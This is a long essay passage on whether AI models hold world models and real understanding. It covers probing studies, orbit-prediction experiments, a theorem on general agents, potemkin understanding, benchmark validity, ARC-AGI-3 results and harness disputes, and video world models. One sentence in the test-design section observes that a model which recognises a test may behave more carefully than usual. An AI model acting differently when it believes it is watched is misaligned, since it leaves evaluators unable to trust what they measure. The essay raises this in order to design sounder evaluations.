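The intersection probe missed the problem because it tests only whether a model represents the states, and a world model also needs the rule for moving between them. Checking that the next move is legal can be an even weaker test. A version of Connect Four could have seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, with play continuing until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

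Training data made a large difference. A model trained on random wanderings through Manhattan scored 50% on the same-place test and still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were detours. Presumably the wanderings included many combinations of streets that no shortest route uses. Training data also mattered when Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to Othello. The model trained on random legal games did well and the one trained on championship games did badly, although their scores on the older tests had been similar.

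The taxi models were small and had learned only from directions, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the leading models of 2026 would navigate Manhattan. The researchers also tested eight general language models of the time on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating arrangement. But it scored only 21% on a test of whether it treated different sets of clues alike when they left the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 is long out of date, but its results show that a model can solve such puzzles without keeping a consistent picture of the seats.

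### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's force law.

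Researchers trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further on a small sample of true forces and had it predict the rest. Someone who knew Newton's law would need very few examples, but the model predicted the forces poorly. A program that searches for formulas to fit data found a different formula for the model's forces in each of five groups of solar systems. In one group, the best match was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which makes no physical sense. A simple method given the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law in all five groups, so the task was feasible.

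A smaller test covered o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models of mid-2025. Each was given a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, described only as "outcomes", and had to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor. The models could surely have recited Newton's law, so they probably failed to see that it applied, like the pupil who knew about the Earth's tilt. But the test used only five solar systems, and newer models have replaced all three.

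One objection is that predicting an orbit doesn't require forces, since Kepler did it without them. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reran a simplified version of the experiment and found that this partly explained why the original model hadn't learned forces, and that the format of the data explained the rest. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places, and it learned only roughly which place each token stood for. Without accurate positions it could hardly compute distances, let alone forces.

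Liu and colleagues therefore gave their models ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that the models learned to cope with their own small errors. They also varied how much of the past each model could see. Newton's law needs only the last two positions, because over a short time Δ*t*

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + *a*(Δ*t*)²

where *a* is the acceleration towards the sun. Probes of a model that saw 100 past positions could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. In a model that saw only two positions, the force was almost perfectly readable and the ellipse less so. The model that used ellipses was better at long-range prediction.

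So this kind of network can learn to represent force, but it did so cleanly only after the researchers removed the data that made ellipses easy to fit. They also had to know in advance to look for force. The network is trained to predict, and Kepler's method predicts ordinary orbits better. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the force-based model would cope with situations unlike its training data, though they didn't test this. If they are right, the ellipse is a real but shallow world model. It would be little use if a second star passed close by, because the planet would no longer follow an ellipse.

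### What broad competence guarantees

The taxi model did well at ordinary trips without a coherent map. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that there is a limit to how far a system can get that way. If an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of long-term goals, someone can work out the rules of its environment solely from how it acts on each goal.

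The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) never change. The agent must handle every goal made of up to *n* successive sub-goals, and its chance of success must always be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The estimate *P̂* recovered from its behaviour then satisfies

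|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For example, suppose the true probability is 0.5 and the agent's success rate is never more than 10% below the best possible. If the agent pursues goals with up to 101 sub-goals, its behaviour reveals the probability to within about 7.5 percentage points. With up to 10,001 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.75 points.

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a robot is pushing a sticky door that opens with probability *p* on each push. The robot can meet its goal if the door opens more than *k* times in *n* pushes or if it opens *k* times or fewer, but its first action commits it to one of these outcomes. A competent robot bets on "more" when *k* is small and on "fewer" when *k* is large, switching at around *k* = *np*. An observer can estimate *p* by finding the switching point and dividing it by *n*. Longer goals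 give better estimates, just as 10,000 coin tosses reveal a coin's bias better than ten do.

The theorem applies only to agents that are competent at every goal in the class. The taxi model was competent at only one kind of goal, so it isn't a counterexample. For the same reason, we can infer little from the theorem about an agent that excels at programming but fails at tasks involving doors. At *n* = 1 the bound becomes infinite, so a system that only responds well to its immediate situation may have no world model to recover. The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent contains a tidy map like the one in Othello-GPT. The information must be present in how the agent chooses its actions, but it could be in a form that no probe would find.

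Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to partly hidden environments, such as a kitchen with closed cupboards. It also notes that, under one definition of goals in such environments, nothing can be recovered if every state looks the same to the agent. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average. It proves that the agent's memory must distinguish any histories that call for different predictions, but that simple bets can't recover the predictions themselves, even from a perfect agent.

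### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz think world models are only part of what researchers have found. Their *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes three levels of understanding (conceptual, state-of-the-world and principled) and offers an internal mechanism as evidence for each.

The mechanism for conceptual understanding is a "feature", a direction in the space of a layer's activity that stands for one thing however it is described. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a layer's activity into a much longer list of numbers, under a penalty that keeps nearly all of them at zero. Anthropic's researchers used one on the model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they set the feature to ten times its normal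 maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but such an extreme setting doesn't reveal much about the feature's ordinary role.

State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts. Some weights in a language model map the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge to one that includes "in San Francisco", so activating the first also activates the second. These connections stay fixed after training. For facts that change, Beckmann and Queloz rely on Othello-GPT, which updates its internal representation of the board after every move.

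The evidence for principled understanding is a circuit, a part of the network that carries out one general procedure. The clearest example comes from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained a tiny network to add numbers modulo 113. Numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. They trained the network on 30% of all possible sums. At first it memorised these and got most others wrong, but after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

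It had learned to treat each number as an angle. To add two numbers, it combined their angles *x* and *y* using formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

Turning past a full circle takes care of the wrapping. With only one circle, 12 and 14 score nearly as well as the correct answer, 13, so the network repeats the calculation at five speeds of rotation. Only the correct answer scores highly at all five. Nanda and colleagues tested the network with this circuit switched off, and then with everything else switched off, and saw the circuit gradually take over from memorisation. The training had penalised large weights, which favoured a compact procedure over a table of 12,769 sums. This fits Wilkenfeld's account of understanding as compression very well.

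The evidence is strongest for concepts, because it comes from a large commercial model. Beckmann and Queloz also cite circuits in commercial models, including one that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to decide where to break a line, but most of the fully explained circuits are in toy models. They stress that a model's better mechanisms exist alongside memorised phrases and crude shortcuts. A model could therefore have an excellent representation of warfarin and still answer a particular question about it from a partly memorised sentence. Researchers would have to trace how the model produced that answer to find out which it used.

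### Using a map and making one

Wu raises a different limit with the two systems that share a map, where only one system can draw a new map. Othello-GPT learned its board from lists of moves during training, which had ended by the time anyone used the model. The trained model uses that board, but the experiments don't show that it could work out the board of another game from a few transcripts. The network with the addition circuit also formed its map during training, and the circuit doesn't show that the network could learn a different operation from examples.

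Wu also distinguishes between ways of getting a new map. A system might be able to build one from a full description but not from observations, or from observations it is given but not from ones it must choose. For example, suppose two learners would do equally well with a prepared list of answers about an unfamiliar category, but each is instead allowed to ask sixteen questions. One asks sixteen different questions, while the other asks the same question sixteen times and learns almost nothing. Keeping the map afterwards is a separate ability.

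An assistant in someone's home would need most of these. It might know a lot about kitchens in general, but it has to learn where things are in this one, look in the right cupboard when it isn't sure, and remember the next day what it found. Its harness can supply the memory by saving notes, in which case Wu would credit the ability to the whole system and not to the model alone. One way to test directly for map-making is to give a system an unfamiliar game whose rules it has to discover by playing.

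### Are states enough?

Gupta and Pruthi's domino computer is meant to show that a system that could build an accurate world model of anything it met might still not understand what it was looking at. To test whether 641 is prime, someone lines up 641 dominoes at the entrance and tips the first one over. The falling dominoes set off loops that check whether the number can be divided by 2, 3, 5 and so on. If any loop finds a divisor, a signal runs down one line of dominoes, the "divisor stretch". Otherwise, it runs down another, the "prime stretch".

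The state of this machine is which dominoes are standing and which have fallen, and the rule is that each falling domino knocks over the next and then springs back up. This description fits the formal definition, but when a domino stays up, it explains that only by what the neighbouring dominoes did, not by the fact that 641 is prime.

One could reply that "641 is prime" could be a state, since *s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*) doesn't require states to be physical positions. Othello-GPT's board is already more abstract than the list of moves it receives as input. A model that included primality would be more useful, because it could also predict what a prime-testing machine made of water pipes would do.

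Gupta and Pruthi accept that this move would deal with their example. But they object that no evidence could then count against world models, and that the move is circular because it explains understanding by putting understanding into the states.

It seems that evidence could count against the enriched model, because researchers can name a state in advance and then fail to find it. The charge that no evidence could do so applies to people who add states after the fact. Researchers have tested for gravitational force in this way, and found it in one model of orbits but not in another. Someone could similarly train a network on the domino computer, probe it for primality, alter what the probe finds, and see whether the network now predicts that the other stretch will fall.

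The charge of circularity is harder to answer. A model that tracks every domino and a model that also tracks primality both satisfy the formal definition, but only the second contains the reason for the result, so understanding must require more than having a world model. Gupta and Pruthi find the same gap in mathematics. Following Henri Poincaré, they hold that understanding a proof means seeing why its steps come in the order they do. A program that checks a proof line by line can confirm that every step is valid without identifying the steps that contain the main ideas.

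## Behavioural tests of understanding

Most people who judge an AI system cannot examine its internal activity or trace how it produced an answer, so they give it questions and look at the score. Schools judge pupils in much the same way, and many benchmarks come straight from school and professional exams, so it seems natural to treat a high score as a sign of understanding in a machine too.

Whether this is justified depends on how machines go wrong. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that an exam covers only a tiny part of its subject. It still works for people because they misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question about the middle line will reveal the mistake.

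In their framework, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every relevant string of text, such as a possible definition or example, as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *c*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with *c* on all of them must be *c*. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but its interpretation *f* differs from *c*.

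Suppose twenty yes-or-no questions cover everything about a concept. There are 2^20 possible patterns of answers, or about a million. If people only ever produce the right pattern and ten wrong ones, four well-chosen questions may be enough to rule out all ten. But a machine that could produce any pattern might answer those four correctly and still give any of 65,536 patterns of answers to the other sixteen, only one of which is right. These four questions are therefore a valid test of machines only if machines don't misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do.

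### Correct definitions and faulty use

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for such misunderstandings in seven models. They asked each model to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models then had to decide whether examples fitted the concept, write their own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit.

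The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When they defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks, and they misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples (a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing). In one case, GPT-4o gave a combination of answers that is hard to imagine from a person. It correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce one, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme.

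A second test measured whether models were consistent with themselves. Each model wrote an example of a concept (or a deliberate non-example) and later, in a separate query, judged whether it was an example of that concept. On a scale from 0 for perfect consistency to 1 for chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.03. In a third test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then answered the new questions and graded their own answers. The average failure rate was 0.62 on the same kind of scale, which means that about 31% of the grades were failures.

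One weakness is that no human comparison group took these tests. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet couldn't write a line of iambic pentameter. Some of the failures at writing may therefore show a lack of skill rather than a lack of understanding. Skill is less of a problem in the tests of judging examples, where the models also did badly.

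The two automated tests also ranked the models very differently. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o were the least consistent about their own examples, but they had two of the three lowest failure rates when grading their own answers. If both tests measured how well a model understands concepts, their rankings should have been more alike.

Newer models have replaced all the models in the study, so its failure rates are a poor guide to the systems of December 2026. The argument about exams doesn't depend on those rates. If a model scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions, we can expect it to score about 95% on more questions of the same kind. To conclude anything more from the score, we need evidence about what the model's misunderstandings are like.

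### What else a score can measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. An arithmetic exam of long word problems is partly a reading test, so a pupil who is good at arithmetic could fail it. AI benchmarks have similar flaws, and most of these flaws make systems look better than they are.

The simplest problem is leaked questions, which a model may answer from memory. Keeping the questions private helps, but no longer solves the problem completely. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report giving Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles from their own benchmark as grids of digits. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours the benchmark uses for those digits, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. The model had evidently learned a lot from the public puzzles. A developer could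 also train a model on millions of similar generated puzzles, so that the private ones would hardly be new to it even though it had never seen them. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had done this on purpose, or how much it had raised the scores.

Shortcuts are a different problem, because a model can answer new questions correctly for a bad reason. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier was recognising horses partly by a source tag printed on many of the horse photographs. It did well on test photographs with the same tag. Removing the tag revealed the shortcut, which a higher test score would not have done.

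A test can also sample too narrowly. People often treat a language model's score on a medical exam as a measure of its medical understanding, though they wouldn't conclude that a program that reads X-rays well understands vision in general. The Manhattan taxi model, for example, did very well until a few roads were closed. An average score can hide a narrow but serious gap. A system that gets 98% of questions about medicines right might get every question about blood thinners wrong.

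Whether a model can recall a fact can depend on the direction in which the question is asked. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could usually name the mother of a celebrity such as Tom Cruise, but could identify the child from the mother's name only about a third of the time. A benchmark that asked in only one direction would have overestimated or underestimated what GPT-4 knew about these families.

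Finally, a model's score depends on the harness, the software that runs it. Poetiq, an AI company, built one that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its solutions to ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. According to Chollet and colleagues, this raised accuracy from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31, with no change to the model.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to avoid leaks and shortcuts by making every task new. François Chollet, an AI researcher, created the first in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which is how he defines intelligence. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds to solve an average puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and about five minutes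 in ARC-AGI-2.

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the puzzles with 135 short games. The foundation's report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a screen of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a square, and nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so a player can rely on little except basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and things that pursue goals. Nothing on the screen changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help.

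This is close to a direct test of what Wu calls mapmaking, and it covers four abilities. In one game, the player has some paint and a container that can turn. Exploration means trying the controls to see what they do. Modelling means working out that one key turns the container, that another dips it in the paint, and that the container's position determines which side gets painted. Goal-setting means guessing that the pattern in the corner of the screen is the one to copy. Planning and execution mean finding the right sequence of turns and dips, and changing it if something unexpected happens.

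The score compares the number of moves a system needs with the number people needed. If *a* is the system's number of moves on a level and *h* is the median among the people who completed it,

level score = (*h*/*a*)²

A system that takes twice as many moves as people on a level gets 25% for it, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Using fewer moves than people earns a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last is worth 5/15 of the total and the first 1/15. A system that matches people on the first three levels of that game and then gets stuck scores 40%. If it needs twice as many moves on those levels, it scores 10%. The time a system spends thinking does not affect its score.

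The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but the designers kept only games that at least two of ten testers from the public finished. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

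In March 2026 the best leading model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Later that spring ARC Prize studied 160 replays of two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had done no better. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that they often noticed what a control did but couldn't fit it into a theory of the game. In the paint game, Opus had seen the container turn by its fourth move and the paint by its sixth, but it never realised that it should turn the container before dipping it.

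In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 moves despite wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. It matters to have several levels because a test with only the first would have counted this as a success.

Scores then rose very quickly. The table below uses ARC Prize's *Results* and other ARC Prize reports, OpenAI's own test of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the standard-harness scores for October and November from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. The two score columns use different harnesses.

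| Model | 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra, running with OpenAI's settings, used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Chollet's foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

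Astra's notes are probably better evidence of understanding than its score. It invented a shorthand for each game, and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a mechanism with parts that change length. In a separate test where it could run code, it played a maze game with guards by writing one program to find routes, another for combat and a third for moving patrols. It then wrote a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Researchers needed a probe to find the board inside Othello-GPT, but here they could simply read much of the world model. (People had no such tools when they played, so that test can't be compared with theirs.)

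Doing well on the older puzzles doesn't guarantee any of this. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher on the puzzles, at 83.9%, but got 72.44% on the games. Different harnesses may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

### Which score describes the system?

GPT-6 Astra's two scores came from the same model on the same private games. What changed was how much it could remember.

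A model like Astra reasons privately before it replies. Under the standard harness, it begins each move with a record of the game and any notes it wrote in its earlier replies, but not the reasoning behind them. OpenAI found in July that this harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 squares, so the record could hold about 40 screens at most. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on every move, and gradually lost the evidence it needed to do so.

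The provider's settings carry the private reasoning over from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, they replace it with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction. Astra's best run with these settings also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The argument for the standard score is that all models should face the same conditions, and that a general system should cope with simple ones. The foundation also had good reason to distrust special harnesses. It had hired researchers to build some around three of the public games, and then tried them on the others. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% presumably came from the harness's designers.

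Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, makes a similar complaint about Astra and objects to OpenAI declaring an "AGI era" based on the higher score it got with its own settings. With those settings, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort under the standard harness.

I don't think this supports the title.

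OpenAI's settings contain nothing about the games, so Astra had to work out the rules itself. The same kind of memory also helped a weaker model much less. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with it, on easier games. Constantin is right to criticise another comparison, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because those scores came from different harnesses. Under the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement.

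The argument for the higher score is that it measures the system people use. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and both ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, keep that reasoning. The human testers could also remember their thoughts between moves, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning is hardly neutral. Chollet has largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer. He acknowledges that different settings make it harder to compare companies fairly, and wants the settings and costs reported clearly. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

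The higher score seems to be the better description of Astra as OpenAI deploys it. The lower score is a warning to other developers, because a company that built a home assistant on the same model, but with software that discarded the model's reasoning, might get something much closer to the 62.7% system. Even that system probably beats the average human tester, who scored an estimated 48% on easier games.

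In the foundation's annual competition, by contrast, entrants design their agents specifically for the benchmark. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $700,000 for a perfect score. Faisal reports that nobody had won that prize when the results came out on 4 December, and that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Entrants had to work with far less computing power than the leading companies. Frieder's (2026) *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an openly available model, one graphics card and no internet connection. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. Frieder credits the result to many design choices together, so it is evidence about the whole system and its designer more than about the model.

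ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said at the launch that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that. It describes the benchmark as having a "tightly bounded scope and format", with games that always respond to a move in the same way and have a fixed goal. Neither is true of a kitchen. Developers could also have trained their models on thousands of invented games in the same format, which has been public since March, although the private games themselves are still secret. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

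### Testing for depth and for nuance

A convincing test of deep understanding would have to use cases that nobody could answer from familiar examples, and check the reasons as well as the answers. An examiner could invent a blood thinner, describe how it works in the body, and ask which common medicines would be dangerous with it. No training text could mention the drug, because it doesn't exist. The examiner could then change one fact, so that the kidneys clear the drug instead of the liver, and ask which earlier answers should change. A system that had only learned a list of dangerous pairs would have little basis for answering.

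ARC-AGI-3 already does part of this, because theories that worked by luck fail on later levels. It could do more if players had to predict the result of a move they have never tried, or if one rule changed halfway through a game to show which of their beliefs they revise. In either kind of test, people should answer the same questions, to show which mistakes are peculiar to machines. The examiner should also vary the wording and report results for more than one harness.

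ARC-AGI-3 can't provide much evidence about nuance, because its games deliberately leave out language, culture and other people. Testing nuance needs a different design, and matched pairs are the natural choice. In one version, the box on the counter contains warfarin, and in the other it contains vitamin C. Everything else is the same, and the system gets credit only if it handles both correctly. A system that always warns against ibuprofen would get half of the cases right but none of the pairs, while one that guessed at random would get about a quarter of the pairs right. Other pairs should differ only in something irrelevant, such as the colour of the box, to check that the answer stays the same.

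The examiner should leave the important detail among many other things on the counter without pointing it out. The question should come up during an ordinary task, since a model that recognises a test may be more careful than usual. Pharmacists should agree on the right answers beforehand, and the examiner should drop or separately report the cases they can't agree on.

Some cases also need more than a multiple-choice test, which wouldn't let the system ask the bus driver what happens on her working days. A better test would have someone play the driver, make her phone's log available without telling the system about it, and give the system credit for finding out about the route with no toilet before recommending anything.

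## Physical surroundings and other people

Hassabis's forecast described a system that understands "everything around you", which for most users means both objects and people. Unlike objects, which stay where they are until something moves them, people act on their beliefs, which may be wrong, and may not say what they want. Models also learn about objects and people from different material. Text contains many examples of people explaining, misleading and misunderstanding one another, but it rarely mentions basic physical facts, such as that a cup that has rolled behind the toaster is still there, because readers already know them.

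### Learning from video

Developers could train a network on video much as they train one on text, by hiding part of a clip and having the network fill in the missing pixels. But most pixels aren't worth predicting. A network filling in a lawn, for example, is penalized for every misplaced blade of grass, even though nobody could have predicted where the blades would be.

V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, predicts a summary of the hidden part instead of its appearance. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the training, which works roughly like this:

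1. Researchers hide some patches of a clip.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches, *x*, into lists of numbers.
3. A second network, the predictor, uses these to estimate the lists for the hidden patches.
4. Training shrinks the gap between those estimates and the lists that an encoder produces when it sees the whole clip, *y*.

The penalty is the total size of the differences, |*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *Ē*(*y*)|, over the hidden patches. An encoder that gave every patch the same numbers would make prediction perfect, but it would be useless. To prevent this, the targets come from *Ē*, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of the original's. Training never adjusts the copy directly.

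From more than a million hours of internet video, the model learned how scenes tend to change, but not how a robot's own movements affect them. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and a record of the arm's movements. This predictor predicts the next state from the current state and an action, so it is a world model in the ordinary sense.

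A person gives the arm a task by supplying a photograph of the finished result. The software simulates hundreds of movements in the model, refines those whose predicted outcome looks most like the photograph, carries out the first step and then plans again from the new view. In two laboratories that were new to the model, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Each laboratory ran only ten trials per object, so the true rates could be quite different. Cosmos, a video generator trained further on the same robot data, never succeeded at this task and took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. These results support predicting summaries instead of pixels, at least for this purpose.

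The researchers helped the arm by trying several camera positions until they found one that worked well. They also supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, so the model never had to infer that it should grasp the cup before moving it.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) removed the intermediate photographs. Its largest model has 8 billion weights and learned from about 15,000 hours of video of 12 kinds of robot. Abilities appeared in a fairly regular order as training increased, and the models learned where the arm would go long before they learned how it would affect other objects. In a simulated kitchen, models could move the arm to a chosen place after about 10^20 arithmetic operations of training. Getting around an obstacle took between 10^21 and 10^22, and pushing an object took about 10^22, even though a push counted as a success if the object just moved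 towards its target.

The main alternative is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera pictures and a written instruction and produces the robot's movements directly. Developers usually build one from a model that already handles text and images. Zholus and colleagues ran one called π0.5 on the same real robot arm:

| Task | RoboJEPA, given a photograph | π0.5, given an instruction |
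|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 67% | 5% |
| Lift it | 50% | 0% |
| Pick it up and place it elsewhere | 27% | 53% |

The two systems had different training and different kinds of goal, so the table can't show which approach is better. Oddly, π0.5 could often carry an object to a new place, which involves lifting it, but it never succeeded when told to lift. Zholus and colleagues suspect that verbs such as "lift" were rare in its training data. If so, π0.5 could make the movement but hadn't connected it to the word, which is a failure of grounding.

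Google's Gemini Robotics models also belong to this family. In July, *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one model could now control a humanoid's whole body, although its dexterity still lagged. On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor that DeepMind describes as more dexterous, reliable and safe.

### Scenes to walk around in

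DeepMind's Genie models generate pixels. Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can explore at 24 frames per second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain in *Genie 3* that the model has no explicit three-dimensional representation of the scene. It produces each frame from the description, the user's movements and the earlier frames. If the user turns back towards some trees, the model has to refer to earlier frames to draw the same trees again, and it could refer back about a minute.

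Such scenes are useful for practice because a robot can repeatedly drop simulated glasses without breaking real ones. DeepMind set its agent SIMA goals in Genie 3's worlds. Genie 3 received SIMA's movements but not its goals, so it couldn't bias events towards success. Users can also type in a sudden change, such as a storm or a new character, to test how an agent responds.

Genie 4 followed in October 2026 and added sound. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, though DeepMind's own page gives only about a minute of continuous interaction. A Gemini model breaks the user's request into steps, monitors the scene and adjusts the steps if the user intervenes. Gemini may therefore be partly responsible when something in a Genie 4 scene has a sensible consequence.

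Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists limitations that are important for the 2030 forecast. Objects can change or drift, especially in longer sessions, and the model can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. A generated kitchen could look convincing even if the box of warfarin on the counter had turned into something else while the user was looking away. Such errors may be tolerable in training, where a robot needs thousands of plausible kitchens, but an assistant in someone's home has to be right about that particular kitchen.

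### Testing a sense of physics and space

Babies look longer at events that break physical laws, so psychologists use looking time to test whether babies understand, for example, that objects still exist when out of sight. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains how researchers adapt this method to video models. They measure how far each frame departs from the model's prediction and treat the gap as surprise. If the model has the right expectations, surprise should be higher for an impossible version of an event than for a possible version.

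IntPhys2, a 2025 benchmark, uses such pairs to test four principles. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) lists them as permanence, immutability, continuity and solidity, which mean that objects don't vanish, turn into other objects, jump from place to place or pass through each other. Florian Bordes and colleagues, who built the benchmark, found that people judged almost every case correctly, while most models scored near the 50% expected from guessing.

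Results on older tests were much better. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) cites work in which JEPA models showed intuitive physics, while pixel generators and multimodal language models scored close to chance. The first V-JEPA got 98% on the original IntPhys. But IntPhys2 has moving shadows, natural obstructions and moving cameras, like those on smart glasses. The simplest reading is that V-JEPA's expectations were real but didn't extend far beyond tidy scenes, which makes them shallow in the sense used here.

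Surprise scores can also reflect irrelevant differences between the videos. If the impossible video contained a flickering shadow that the possible one lacked, a model that reacted only to the flicker would pass, even if it had no expectations about the vanishing ball. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) therefore marks where and when each violation becomes visible and measures the model's error only there.

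Minimal Video Pairs, a benchmark by Benno Krojer and colleagues, instead tests systems with questions in words. Each question is paired with two nearly identical clips that have opposite answers, and a system gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. Guessing scores 25%, and people score about 93%. In 2025, V-JEPA 2 combined with a language model scored 44.5%, a leading result for systems of its size.

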